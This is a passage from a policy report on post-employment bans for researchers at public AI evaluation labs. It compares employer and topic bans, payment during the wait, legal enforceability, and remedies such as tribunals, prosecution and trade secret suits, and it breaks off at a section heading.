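| One-year employer ban from last access | 1 March | 9 months | 12 months |
| Ten-month employer ban from last access | 1 January | 7 months | 10 months |
| Matter ban with a written list | At once | None | 3 months |

The flat one-year ban keeps her out of B for five months longer than the ten-month ban that runs from last access. The extra protection for A falls between the tenth and fifteenth months after she last saw its model, when many training secrets will give A much less of a lead. A colleague who read A's data on his last afternoon would also be barred for 12 months after leaving. She would therefore wait 15 months from her last access while he waited only 12, although her knowledge is older.

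The ten-month ban depends on accurate records. If the log showed that she opened a file about A's next model on 20 May, her ban would last until 20 March.

Under a matter ban she could start at B straight away, so the protection depends on the list. The lab needs two versions of it. The full version describes the findings, and only the researcher and the lab hold it. B receives a copy with topics broad enough to hide what lies behind them. The list for this researcher might read:

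| Full list, for the researcher and the lab | B's copy: she may not work on | When the entry ends |
|---|---|---|
| The expected release date of A's model "Silver Otter" | The timing of B's releases | A releases or cancels the model |
| Silver Otter's scores on the lab's cyberattack tests | Cyber evaluations of any company's models | The lab or A publishes the scores |
| A way past its safeguards that still worked on 1 March | Attacking or designing model safeguards | The lab confirms a fix in every affected model |
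| A's account of a training method that failed on long tasks | Training models to do long tasks | 1 January |
| The finding that A's internal monitoring catches a failure that B's misses | Monitoring models inside the company | 1 January |
| Unused questions for the lab's next round of tests | Preparing models for the lab's tests, and any dealings with the lab | The lab retires the questions |

The entries should also cover later versions of Silver Otter while the same finding applies to them. A can check the entries on its own model for mistakes without learning where the researcher is going. On 1 January the lab should review any entries still open. From then on, her confidentiality duty can protect the remaining secrets without a bar on whole topics. If that bar continued, an unfixed weakness in one model could keep her out of safeguards work for years.

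The lab can then compare the list with the job. If B has hired her to study how its chatbot affects lonely users, the list doesn't rule out any of the work, and the matter ban is enough. If B wants her to lead the training of agents that work on their own for days, the list rules out most of the job. B would be paying her to avoid her own team's work, and the lab would have to trust that she did. In that case the lab should bar her from B until 1 January.

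As a compromise, she could join B in June to study the chatbot's users and move to the agents team in January. This spares her seven months of waiting, but it works only if B reliably keeps the two jobs apart. The lab should get B's written promise to do so before it agrees.

### Whether to pay for the wait

Some AI companies pay former staff while barring them from joining a rival. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* relays a Business Insider report that DeepMind does this with some of its British staff for up to a year. Fortune (2025) put the range at six to 12 months. Google has defended the terms as standard, but TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes researchers who complain bitterly about them. Full pay does not make up for missing a year of progress in a field that changes every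 few months.

France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay former employees for the duration of a non-compete. Britain considered the same rule in 2020. According to the law firm Blake Morgan, the government instead proposed in 2023 to cap non-competes at three months, but never legislated for it.

The best reason for a public lab to pay is that the ban mostly benefits other people. The researcher gives up income so that A's secrets stay safe and companies keep granting access. Payment also forces the lab to consider whether each ban is worth the money, since an unpaid ban costs it nothing. But ministers may find it hard to defend paying well-qualified people not to work, and some of the money would go to people who would have taken a few months off anyway.

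Giving six months' full pay to every leaver who joins an AI company would cost a public lab 5% of its payroll if 20% of staff leave each year and half of them go to AI companies. Both turnover figures are assumptions, because no public lab's real figures are available. In a lab with 200 staff, about the size of AISI, 40 people would leave each year and 20 of them would join AI companies, so the lab would pay for 10 person-years.

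More generally, the share of payroll is the turnover rate, times the share of leavers under a ban, times the length of the ban in years, times the share of salary the lab pays. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Leavers the lab pays | Person-years of pay | Share of payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 5% |
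| Only a quarter of the 20 know a rival's secrets | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25% |
| The lab pays 80% of salary | 20 | 8 | 4% |
| Everyone waits seven months, as in the worked case | 20 | 11.7 | 5.8% |
| Everyone waits a year | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Turnover is 30% | 30 | 15 | 7.5% |

These figures assume that leavers earn the lab's average salary. Researchers who attract offers from AI companies probably earn more, so the true share would be somewhat higher. Even so, the second row shows that choosing whom to ban by their access saves far more than cutting the rate of pay. A lab that bans only those who know a rival's secrets could pay them in full for about a quarter of the cost of paying all 20.

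Paying the old salary during a cooling-off period also leaves researchers with much less than a private lab would pay. An AISI red-team researcher at the top of the scale would receive £72,500 for six months. Six months on the Anthropic salary range of £260,000 to £370,000 would bring in £130,000 to £185,000, before any shares. A public lab can't match that, but paying the old salary can keep people from having to live on their savings.

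Researchers lose much more if the cooling-off period is unpaid. Someone who works at the lab for three years and then waits a year without income loses a quarter of four years' earnings, so a £145,000 salary averages £108,750 a year. The loss is a third after a two-year contract and half after a one-year contract. If the lab limits the ban to half the time served, as the European Central Bank does for shorter-serving staff, the loss cannot exceed a third. These are worst cases, because a ban on working for certain employers still allows other work, such as a university post, and a researcher who finds one loses only the difference in pay.

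The lab could save money by paying only people who cannot find suitable work elsewhere, as the European Central Bank does. If a researcher takes a low-paid job during the cooling-off period, the lab could top up her income to her old salary.

### Whether bans put people off

After Sukayri recommended that UN organizations write post-employment restrictions into their contracts, the organizations replied in 2018 that such clauses were not appropriate because the UN's common system of salaries and benefits includes no compensation for them. They also expected the clauses to discourage people from accepting UN jobs, especially in organizations that rely on short contracts. They wrote that a clause an organization cannot enforce "does not make strategic sense" when it needs short-term experts and competes hard for them.

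The objection about short contracts applies fully to a public AI lab, which competes for people with some of the best-paying employers in the world. The objection about pay supports changing the pay as much as it supports dropping the ban. The UN organizations' position was also not entirely consistent. They noted in their reply that UN Secretariat letters of appointment already incorporate any post-employment restrictions in the staff rules, and the Secretariat's one-year ban for procurement staff provides no pay.

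The organizations complained that Sukayri had offered no analysis showing that restrictive clauses work, but they gave no figures on how many recruits the clauses would deter. Research on American revolving-door laws is more informative, although none of it concerns AI researchers.

*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, examined state legislatures as successive states restricted lobbying by former members. After the laws took effect, fewer new candidates ran for election and sitting legislators became less likely to leave. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners regulating electricity and other utilities in states with such laws had less expertise and served shorter terms than those in states without them, and fewer went on to private-sector jobs.

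Both studies suggest that restrictions reduce the number of people willing to serve, but their findings differ on how long people stay. A legislator who can't profit from the office after leaving may stay longer, whereas a commissioner with a professional career elsewhere may want to return to it sooner. A researcher on a two-year contract seems more like the commissioner, and she can't choose to stay if the lab has no permanent post to offer her.

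Studies of private non-competes have measured effects on pay and retention, though these clauses work differently because they tie people to a company that can also raise their pay. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2021 study in which stricter enforcement lowered employees' earnings by up to 4%. In a 2019 study, stricter enforcement led people to stay with their employer, especially in knowledge-intensive occupations.

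An unenforceable clause can still affect people. In a YouGov survey for an earlier British consultation, about half the respondents thought their employer was likely to enforce a non-compete, and the department worries that workers obey clauses no court would uphold. A lab might therefore get a good deal of compliance with a ban it could never enforce, but it would come from the most cautious leavers. The same clause would also deter cautious applicants.

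A single lab will struggle to measure how a post-employment ban affects its recruitment. If it makes 40 offers a year and a new ban raises the refusal rate from 20% to 25%, refusals will rise only from eight to ten, which could easily be chance. It will learn more by asking everyone who turns down an offer whether the ban was a reason. It should also ask people who considered applying but didn't, since the refusal figures don't include them.

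### Companies that manage without a ban

California does not enforce non-competes, and two of the most likely employers of former testers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are based there. They protect their secrets with confidentiality agreements and trade secret law, and use pay and shares to keep staff. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. He had co-led Google's Gemini models and must know far more about them than any outside tester could.

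Many DeepMind researchers still join competitors despite the company's paid bans. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki on research and engineering staff who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, or 60% in total. The figures are global and don't separate people who had to wait from those who didn't. They also don't show whether the wait protected any secrets.

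A serious argument against cooling-off periods for testers is that keeping a tester out of company B protects company A very little if the person who built A's model can start at B next week. It also seems unfair to hold the tester, a lower-paid public servant, to a stricter rule.

But a company that employs people in California risks its own secrets and in return can hire from its rivals, whereas a public lab would be risking secrets that belong to others, which it has no right to do. The lab's testers may also have seen the inner workings of several companies, which few company employees have. The argument does count heavily against bans for people who have seen only one company's model and little about how the company made it, because that company's own departing staff will spread such knowledge faster than any tester.

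### The law on private non-competes

Under English law a non-compete is a restraint of trade, and a court will enforce it only if the employer shows that it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade estimates that about five million employees in Great Britain have one. In November 2025 the department set out options that included a cap on length, a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, and a threshold combined with a three-month cap. The legal news site Mondaq pointed out that compulsory pay was not among them. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, responded by arguing for reform.

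On 9 October 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses. He said some companies had gone "too far" with restrictive practices (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). The announcement did not explain how the law would work (McCafferty, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*), and the Budget later that month added little (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*).

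AI start-ups were among those who had pressed for the change. Сизов reports that Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter in September signed by 20 founders. The letter asked for an end to non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave.

If the new law also covers the government's own contracts, a three-month cap would let the researcher in the worked case join B on 1 September, six months after she last saw A's model. A salary threshold could then remove the ban altogether for many testers. One figure the department mentions is £125,140, which is above most of AISI's red-team pay range.

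Companies may not be able to use garden leave to get round the new law. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects them to use it more if they lose non-competes. But garden leave usually lasts only as long as the notice period, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will look at long notice periods too.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes in April 2024. Techdirt's *FTC Bans Non-Competes, Sparks Instant Lawsuit* (2024) describes how opponents sued almost immediately. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and in September 2025 the Commission dropped its appeal and opened a public inquiry into non-competes. That left the matter mainly to the states. California, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban non-competes. Elsewhere, judges often decide case by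 case, and a carelessly drafted agreement can leave the employer with no enforceable restrictions. Human Resources Director's *North Carolina court strikes down wealth firm's non-compete and non-solicit as overbroad* (2026) reports one ruling that threw out both restrictions.

### When different law applies to a public lab

A public employer can sometimes restrict former staff in ways a private one cannot, because its power to do so comes from legislation and not only from a contract. California, for example, refuses to enforce a company's non-compete, but its Political Reform Act bars many former state officials from paid lobbying of their old agency for a year. If Congress barred CAISI testers from joining certain companies, that federal statute would override California's policy against non-competes. A restriction that appeared only in a CAISI employment agreement would be much harder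 to enforce.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules work mainly through officials' terms of employment, so a former tester could probably object to a long ban as a restraint of trade. DSIT would then have to identify an interest that the ban protects. It could cite the secrets that companies had entrusted to it and the public's need for impartial tests, but not a fear of competition. Ministers could remove much of the doubt by using the coming legislation to give AISI an express power to impose bans, with a maximum length and a right for the researcher to be paid during the ban.

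An international organization writes its own staff rules, and its staff usually bring employment disputes to an internal tribunal instead of a national court. A national ban on non-competes would therefore not normally decide a dispute over a cooling-off period, but the organization would still have to treat former staff fairly under its own rules.

The right to work is a fundamental right in the European Union. The European Ombudsman therefore holds that a restriction on former staff must be necessary for a legitimate public interest and proportionate. This is a good test for any public lab, whatever its legal position.

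A flat one-year ban on every leaver would probably fail the test, because it would cover people who know nothing B could use. The ten-month ban on the researcher who wants to train B's agents is much more likely to pass. It protects secrets that A gave the lab in confidence, and the written list shows why a matter ban would not be enough. It also counts the three months she has already spent away from A's model. If the lab pays her until 1 January and agrees to end the ban early if A publishes its method, she would struggle to argue that the restriction is disproportionate.

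## Enforcing the rules against a former employee

A ten-month ban may be proportionate, but the lab still needs a way to enforce it if the researcher joins company B in the fourth month. In 2017 Sukayri reported that no organization in the UN system had the legal power to enforce its post-employment restrictions. None monitored cooling-off periods, and former staff who ignored them faced no consequences.

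### A signed clause without a court

Sukayri wanted staff, consultants and other contractors to sign a clause stating which activities they must avoid after leaving, and for how long. He expected the clause to give an organization leverage for legal action against anyone who broke it.

In their 2018 reply to Sukayri, the organizations supported the idea only in part. They saw no strategic sense in a clause they could not enforce, and they had no resources to track where former staff went to work. They also worried that repeating one staff rule in a contract would make people doubt the force of all the rules the contract left out.

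The organizations had a point, because UN Secretariat staff have in effect already promised, through their letters of appointment, to obey any cooling-off period. A second signature would remind staff of the promise and make it easier to prove, but there would still be no court to hear the case. Sukayri's clause is more useful for consultants, who may have made no other promise that the organization could enforce.

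The UN does not appear to have gained a stronger remedy since then. Outside the UN system, the OECD told Sukayri it was drafting a confidentiality rule that would extend disciplinary measures to former staff.

### Why UN discipline ends with the job

Employers normally punish misconduct with a reprimand, a loss of pay or grade, or dismissal. Once a researcher has left, the lab can no longer cut their pay or dismiss them. The UN's 2006 bulletin on procurement staff provides for a note in the former employee's file and advice against rehiring them. This might worry someone who hopes for UN consultancy work later, but a researcher with a job at an AI company would have little reason to care. Such a note would matter more if public labs in several countries checked each other's records before hiring.

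The administrative tribunals that hear UN staff disputes cannot help an employer enforce these rules, because only the staff side can start a case. The UN Dispute Tribunal hears claims that current and former staff bring against the organization. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which also serves the OPCW, the IAEA and the European Patent Office, works similarly. Its statute, reproduced in International Law Observer's *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization*, covers complaints that an organization has broken an official's terms of appointment, and the ILO says former officials can complain too. An international AI lab that joined this system could defend its cooling-off decisions there, but could not ask the tribunal to make a former tester obey one.

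The EPO has a cooling-off rule that could lead to such a complaint. Under its *Legal restrictions for former board members* (2019), former members of its boards of appeal must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. The Administrative Council can forbid the job if it relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the integrity of the appeal system.

Few of the ILO tribunal's rulings seem to deal with restrictions of this kind. The closest is Judgment 4394 of 2021, part of which appears in *ILOAT Judgment No. 4394* (2024) on Techrights, a site that campaigns against the EPO's management. In 2015 the EPO's council decided that people who received an EPO retirement pension for health reasons must stop all paid work. Some had started new careers, for example as patent attorneys. According to a reader's account on the site, they won, but the tribunal sent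 the case back to the EPO for a new decision.

That dispute was about pension terms, not conflicts of interest, so it is weak evidence of how the tribunal would treat a ban on joining a rival company. The delay is still a warning, because the matter was unsettled six years after the council's decision, long after any cooling-off period would have ended.

### Suing in a national court

An international organization's immunity doesn't stop it from suing. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities gives the UN the capacity to bring legal proceedings. A lab with similar rights could ask a national court to order a former tester to leave company B.

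A lab that sued a former tester to enforce its rules would face several difficulties. The tester's terms come from the lab's internal rules, and a national judge may decide that the dispute belongs to the staff tribunal, which cannot hear it. She may have worked in Geneva, live in London and report to a manager in San Francisco, so three countries' courts could be involved. Suing would also expose the lab to related counterclaims, such as an allegation that it had suppressed one of her findings. The lab would also have to release internal documents as evidence, some of which might describe the secrets it wants to protect.

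A separate agreement, signed before her first access, can deal with much of this. It should name the governing law and the court that will hear disputes, and the lab should waive its immunity for its own claim and any directly related counterclaim. The agreement could instead provide for arbitration, which can be private. Most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention, although some national laws restrict arbitration of employment disputes. Neither option guarantees that a California judge would stop her from taking a job there.

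The tester's own immunity is less of an obstacle. She keeps immunity after she leaves for what she did in her official role. Telling B about A's training methods is not an official act, so immunity should not protect her. If she copied files while still employed, her lawyer might argue that the copying was part of her work, and the lab should waive immunity to settle the point.

### What the EU can do to former staff

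Article 86 of the EU Staff Regulations makes both current and former officials liable to disciplinary action, and a parallel rule covers former temporary and contract staff. The EU can therefore discipline people after they leave, which the UN bodies cannot do. It can give a former employee a written warning or a reprimand. If the person is already drawing an EU pension, it can withhold part of it for a fixed period, as long as enough remains to live on.

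Suppose a researcher leaves the AI Office after three years and ignores a ban on joining B. EU staff normally need ten years' service to receive an EU pension. If they leave earlier, the EU usually transfers the value of their pension rights to another scheme, where it can no longer withhold anything. If she did qualify for an EU pension, her three years would give her 5.4% of her final basic salary, or €324 a month on a salary of €6,000, since recent recruits earn 1.8% for each year of service.

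AI Office contracts last six years at most, so an evaluator would need other EU service to reach the ten years required for a pension, and she would not draw it until her sixties. For most of these researchers, the penalty in practice is a reprimand, which matters only if they want to work for the EU again.

The threat of losing a pension is a stronger deterrent for someone who is due a large one soon. In 1999 Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner responsible for telecommunications, announced that he would join the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. The EU's governments asked the Court of Justice to take away his pension, and dropped the case after he agreed to delay the move. They relied on a treaty article that applies only to members of the Commission.

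### How the OPCW deals with a breach

The OPCW's procedure is the most detailed model for a lab that holds companies' secrets. Under the OPCW Policy, any unauthorized disclosure of the organization's information is a breach, so the OPCW does not have to show that a leak was deliberate. The definition also mentions misuse for personal advantage or to benefit or damage someone else.

The Director-General must investigate if a member country alleges a breach, or if the facts support a reasonable belief that someone has broken a confidentiality obligation. A preliminary review establishes whether there is a case to answer. Investigators can then interview staff, examine documents and ask countries how they handled the information. The paragraph requiring serving staff and the countries involved to cooperate does not mention former staff.

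The report on the investigation assesses how serious the breach was. It considers whether the person acted deliberately, which obligation they broke, how much damage resulted and what private advantage they gained. If a former employee was responsible, the Director-General can:

- censure them in writing;
- bar them from working for the OPCW again;
- take away financial or other entitlements, such as those linked to its Provident Fund, a staff savings scheme.

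People usually draw their savings from such a fund when they leave, so the last penalty, though it sounds the most serious, may leave nothing to withhold if the leak comes a year later. A lab that wanted a comparable penalty would have to hold back part of a departing researcher's money until the cooling-off period ended, and state this in the original contract.

The Director-General does not need to consult the OPCW's disciplinary committee before punishing a former employee. This speeds up simple cases but works poorly when the former employee accuses the organization itself of wrongdoing. In February 2020 the OPCW announced that investigators had found two former officials in breach of their confidentiality obligations. The case followed leaks that had cast doubt on the official conclusions of the OPCW's inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Supporters of the two men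 call them whistleblowers, but the Director-General disputed that description. Before an AI lab imposes any penalty, someone outside its management should decide whether the disclosure was a protected report.

For a serious breach, the OPCW's Director-General can also waive immunity so that a national court can try the person. The investigation must first establish who was responsible and that the breach caused damage. The person can appeal the waiver. The OPCW also checks whether the person's signed secrecy agreement could support legal action, which is another reason to keep signed copies for years.

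After a waiver, the case depends on the country where the former employee lives. Member countries must take appropriate legal action "to the extent possible", but the Policy does not specify which offences to create or what penalties to set. If the person lives in a country outside the treaty, the Director-General can only try to persuade it to act, and needs approval from the OPCW's governing bodies first.

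The company whose secret leaked has little recourse against the OPCW. Under the Confidentiality Annex, the organization is not liable for breaches by its staff. A 20-member Confidentiality Commission can consider disputes between the OPCW and a member country, but its recommendations are binding only when the dispute is between two countries that agreed in advance to accept its decision. AI companies would probably ask for better terms before giving an international lab access to their models.

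### National offences under the chemical weapons treaty

Some countries have filled the gap with their own laws. In Britain, section 32 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it an offence to disclose information about a particular business that someone obtained under the Act or the treaty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The section applies to any person, so it would still cover an inspector who has left the job. The duty lasts as long as the business continues, with exceptions for consent and for emergencies that endanger the public.

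A similar offence for information obtained under AI access agreements would protect company secrets that the Official Secrets Act leaves out. Prosecutors would have to prove that the tester disclosed the information and that she got it through the lab's work, but not that the disclosure damaged national security. Because the section covers only disclosure, it would not apply to a tester who uses A's method to improve B's model without disclosing it.

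The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies seek compensation for their losses by suing the US government over certain wrongs that OPCW inspectors commit in their official work. The government can pay, and Congress has already waived its immunity from these suits. However, the law may not cover a leak that happens after an inspector has left the OPCW.

### Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty

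A treaty can go further and oblige countries to prosecute. The Euratom Treaty, signed in 1957, created a European community for nuclear energy. Article 194 covers the community's officials, members of its institutions and committees, and anyone else, such as a contractor or visiting researcher, who learns protected information through dealings with its institutions, installations or joint undertakings. They must keep the information from unauthorized people, even after their duties or dealings have ended.

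Each member state must treat a breach as a violation of its own laws on state security or professional secrecy. If another member state or the Commission asks it to prosecute someone within its jurisdiction, it must begin proceedings. A government could not ignore a leak just because the leaker had joined a domestic company it favours.

The article protects only information that a member state or a community institution has placed under a security system, so an unmarked fact about a reactor might fall outside it. It forbids communicating that information but not using it privately. It is also part of a treaty on nuclear energy and gives the AI Office no power over someone who leaks model test results.

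Section 11 of the European Communities Act 1972 put Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty into British law by making it an offence to disclose classified Euratom information. Parliament repealed the Act when Britain left the EU. If an international AI lab relied on a similar treaty, a member country could likewise withdraw and stop enforcing the lab's secrecy rules in its courts.

For such a lab, the best treaty clause would combine Euratom's duty to prosecute with the wider British offence. It should cover named categories of company information whether or not they are classified, apply to people on loan, and exempt protected reports of danger. Countries might resist a duty to prosecute because it limits their prosecutors' discretion. They could at least agree to refer every credible case to a prosecutor and to explain in writing any decision not to prosecute.

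### Penalties for breaking national post-employment rules

A lab that belongs to a national government can use that government's courts. In the United States, someone who breaks the contact bans in 18 U.S.C. 207 faces up to a year in prison, or up to five years if they did so wilfully. The Justice Department can instead bring a civil case, where it only has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. The civil penalty is up to $50,000 for each violation or the amount the person received or was offered for the forbidden conduct, whichever is larger.

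To penalize a former CAISI tester, the department would have to prove that she contacted the government on B's behalf about a matter the law covers. Emails and meeting records often show this. The penalties do not apply to her technical work inside B.

Britain has no equivalent offence for ordinary civil servants who ignore a condition on a new job. Under changes announced in 2025, ministers who seriously break the rules may have to repay their severance pay, but that does not affect a researcher at AISI. DSIT could criticize her publicly or sue her under her contract.

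A lab that pays former employees during a cooling-off period can stop paying as soon as they break the restrictions, without going to court. But losing the pay may not deter them. An AISI researcher at the top of the red-team pay scale who broke a six-month ban to join Anthropic could still be £57,500 to £112,500 better off, before tax and excluding shares, after losing her cooling-off pay. A clause requiring her to repay what she had already received would reduce this gain but not eliminate it.

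### Taking the money: Snepp and Blake

Two intelligence cases show how a government can take the profits a former employee makes by breaking an agreement. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977. He had signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, but he did not submit the manuscript. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information.

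In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ordered Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to hand over his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review. It imposed a constructive trust, which treats someone as holding money for its rightful owner. The government had to prove that Snepp had held a position of trust, signed the agreement and published without review, but not that any secret had leaked. The court noted that a claim for punitive damages might force the government to reveal some of the confidences Snepp had promised to protect.

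American courts still use this remedy. In 2020 a federal court awarded the government more than $5 million that Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, had earned from his memoir and speeches.

In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords reached a similar result in Britain through different legal reasoning. George Blake, an intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, escaped from prison in 1966 and later published his autobiography from Moscow. In 1944 he had signed an undertaking, with no end date, not to disclose official information in a book. Although the information was no longer secret when the book appeared, the court held that the government could claim about £90,000 that the publisher still owed him.

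Courts normally base damages for breach of contract on the claimant's loss. In Attorney General v Blake, the House of Lords allowed a claim on Blake's profits because ordinary remedies were inadequate, the government had a legitimate interest in stopping him from profiting, and the circumstances were exceptional. An AI lab could argue that it has a similar interest because companies will stop sharing information if former testers can sell it. But a court might find a safety researcher's move to a new job far less exceptional than the case of Blake, who had been a Soviet spy.

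Profit from a book is also much easier to trace than profit from a research job. If a new employer pays a former tester £300,000 a year, most of that is for her skill and time. The lab would have to show what part came from breaking her promise. A remedy that takes her profits fits better if she publishes a book without permission, sells a working attack or wins a bet on a release date she learned at the lab. Snepp's case also gives a lab a reason to put any duty to submit manuscripts in a signed agreement.

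Ordinary damages are an even weaker remedy for a breached cooling-off period. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), two people who had sold their share of a care business broke their promises not to compete with it. The UK Supreme Court refused to award damages based on what they might have paid for permission to compete. It said such an award could suit a breach of a confidentiality agreement, where the claimant has in effect lost a valuable asset. A public lab rarely suffers a measurable financial loss when a former tester joins a restricted employer five months early.

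### Trade secret suits

The company whose secret leaked can often sue when the lab cannot. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, only the owner of a secret can bring a claim, but licence holders count as owners. Company A could therefore sue over its training method, and the lab could sue over its own unused test questions if it can show that they have economic value because they are secret.

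As the claimant, A must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and that the former tester acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. The lab can help A with the first point by producing her signed agreement and the access records. To prove use, A needs evidence from inside B, such as code or messages, and usually has to sue before B will hand any over.

The Act also limits what a court can order. A judge may not bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must be based on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, not merely on what she knows. Congress thus rejected the main reason for a cooling-off period, that a person's knowledge can be dangerous even if she has done nothing wrong.

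State law sometimes allows more. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that barred a PepsiCo manager from starting a new job at Quaker for about five months. The court reasoned that he could hardly avoid relying on PepsiCo's plans when making decisions for Quaker. California rejects this theory, known as inevitable disclosure, so it would be of little use against a tester who moves to San Francisco.

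Even in California, a court may restrict a former employee's work if there is evidence that they copied files. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. Within days a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The order worked much like a short matter ban, but xAI got it by citing the files he had allegedly taken, not just what he knew.

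In England, A could sue a former tester directly for breach of confidence. It would have to identify the information precisely and show that she knew it was confidential and used or disclosed it without permission. A could not normally enforce the lab's employment contract against her, because the law that lets outsiders enforce contracts excludes terms that bind employees. To have a contractual claim, A would need a separate undertaking from her. The lab should be wary of arranging one, since testers who have made promises directly to the companies they assess may hesitate to criticize them.

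### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding's case shows how criminal law can be used against someone who takes files. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to prosecutors cited in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Ding founded a company in China while still working at Google, and downloaded the files to his own computer shortly before he left.

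In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reported that the judge found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

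When Ding formed his intent also mattered. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges* reports that the judge doubted Ding's conduct in September or October could prove what he had intended in April. A lab could face the same problem with a tester who copied files in March for a legitimate evaluation and decided in June to take them to B. Dated records of what she opened and when she declared her job talks would help show whether she copied the files before deciding to take them.

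On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and spend two years under supervision after his release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today gives $25,000. Ding has since appealed against his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

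On the theft counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding knowingly took trade secrets, meant them to benefit someone other than Google, and intended or knew that this would harm Google. His uploads gave them a record, which a tester who leaves with only her memory doesn't create. The theft statute also covers communicating a secret without permission, so telling B about A's method could be a crime even if she copied nothing. But to prove it, prosecutors would need a message or a colleague willing to testify.

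Prosecution is also slow. Thirty months passed between Ding's first indictment and his sentence, three times the length of a ten-month ban. A lab should report theft to the police, but it can't rely on a trial to keep a training secret from a rival while the secret is still valuable.

### Choosing a remedy

If a former tester breaks a cooling-off period, the lab's best chance of stopping her in time is an urgent court order based on a separate signed agreement. The lab should prepare the agreement, the access records and a list of protected topics before she leaves, so that its lawyers can apply for the order within days. The other remedies mostly punish a breach or recover money afterwards.

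| Remedy | Who can use it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Note on file and advice against rehiring | UN organizations | Means little to someone with a job in industry |
| Reprimand or reduced pension | EU institutions | Most short-term staff never qualify for an EU pension |
| Censure, rehiring ban or loss of entitlements | OPCW | The person may already have drawn the money |
| Waiver of immunity, then prosecution | OPCW and a member country | Needs a serious breach, proven damage and a suitable national offence |
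| Prosecution under Euratom Article 194 | Member states, including at the request of another state or the Commission | Covers protected nuclear information only |
| Prosecution for disclosing business information | British prosecutors, for chemical weapons inspections | No equivalent for AI, and silent use is not covered |
| Criminal or civil penalties under 18 U.S.C. 207 | US Justice Department | Covers contact with government, not technical work at the new company |
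| Stopping cooling-off pay | A lab that pays it | The new salary may be much higher |
| Urgent court order | The lab, under a signed agreement | The lab must discover the breach quickly, and some courts will not enforce an employer ban |
| Claim on profits | Governments, and perhaps other labs with signed agreements | Hard to separate the profit of a breach from ordinary salary |
| Trade secret suit | The company, or the lab for its own secrets | Needs evidence of misuse, and US federal law does not allow an outright job ban |
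| Prosecution for trade secret theft | National prosecutors | Needs proof of intent, takes years and is difficult if nobody copied a file |

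## Detecting leaks and binding the company that hires

An urgent court order helps only if the lab learns of a breach in time, and most breaches are hard to detect. The lab's systems will have a record if a former tester copied a file, but not if the tester relies on memory.

### How former employers check

Few employers check whether former staff obey restrictions. In her April 2026 decision, the European Ombudsman found that only four of 15 EU agencies had provisions for doing so: the banking, insurance and food safety authorities and the office that supports Europe's telecoms regulators.

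The food safety authority has the most active system. It searches the web for the names of former senior staff once a year, and reminds them of their duties every six months for two years. The European Banking Authority (EBA) also checks on former senior staff annually, but relies on their old line managers to notice a change of job and sends a reminder after a year. Several agencies tell the new employer about any conditions. Some also tell the current staff who need to know, so that they know whether a former colleague who calls them is under a lobbying ban.

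These measures take little staff time. If 40 people leave a lab each year and it follows each of them for two years, it has to run 80 searches and send 160 reminders a year. At half an hour each, the searches take about one working week. The UN organizations that said they lacked the resources to track former staff could probably manage this, at least for the people who had the most access.

A search can reveal that a former tester has changed jobs, and it may turn up a paper, patent or conference talk on a topic she agreed to avoid, but it can't reveal what she says in a meeting. An agency that suspects a breach first asks the former employee and her new employer about it, and the new employer may have strong reasons to protect her. Two American cases, in which investigators obtained the emails and phone records, show in much more detail how such leaks happen.

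### KPMG and the secret inspection lists

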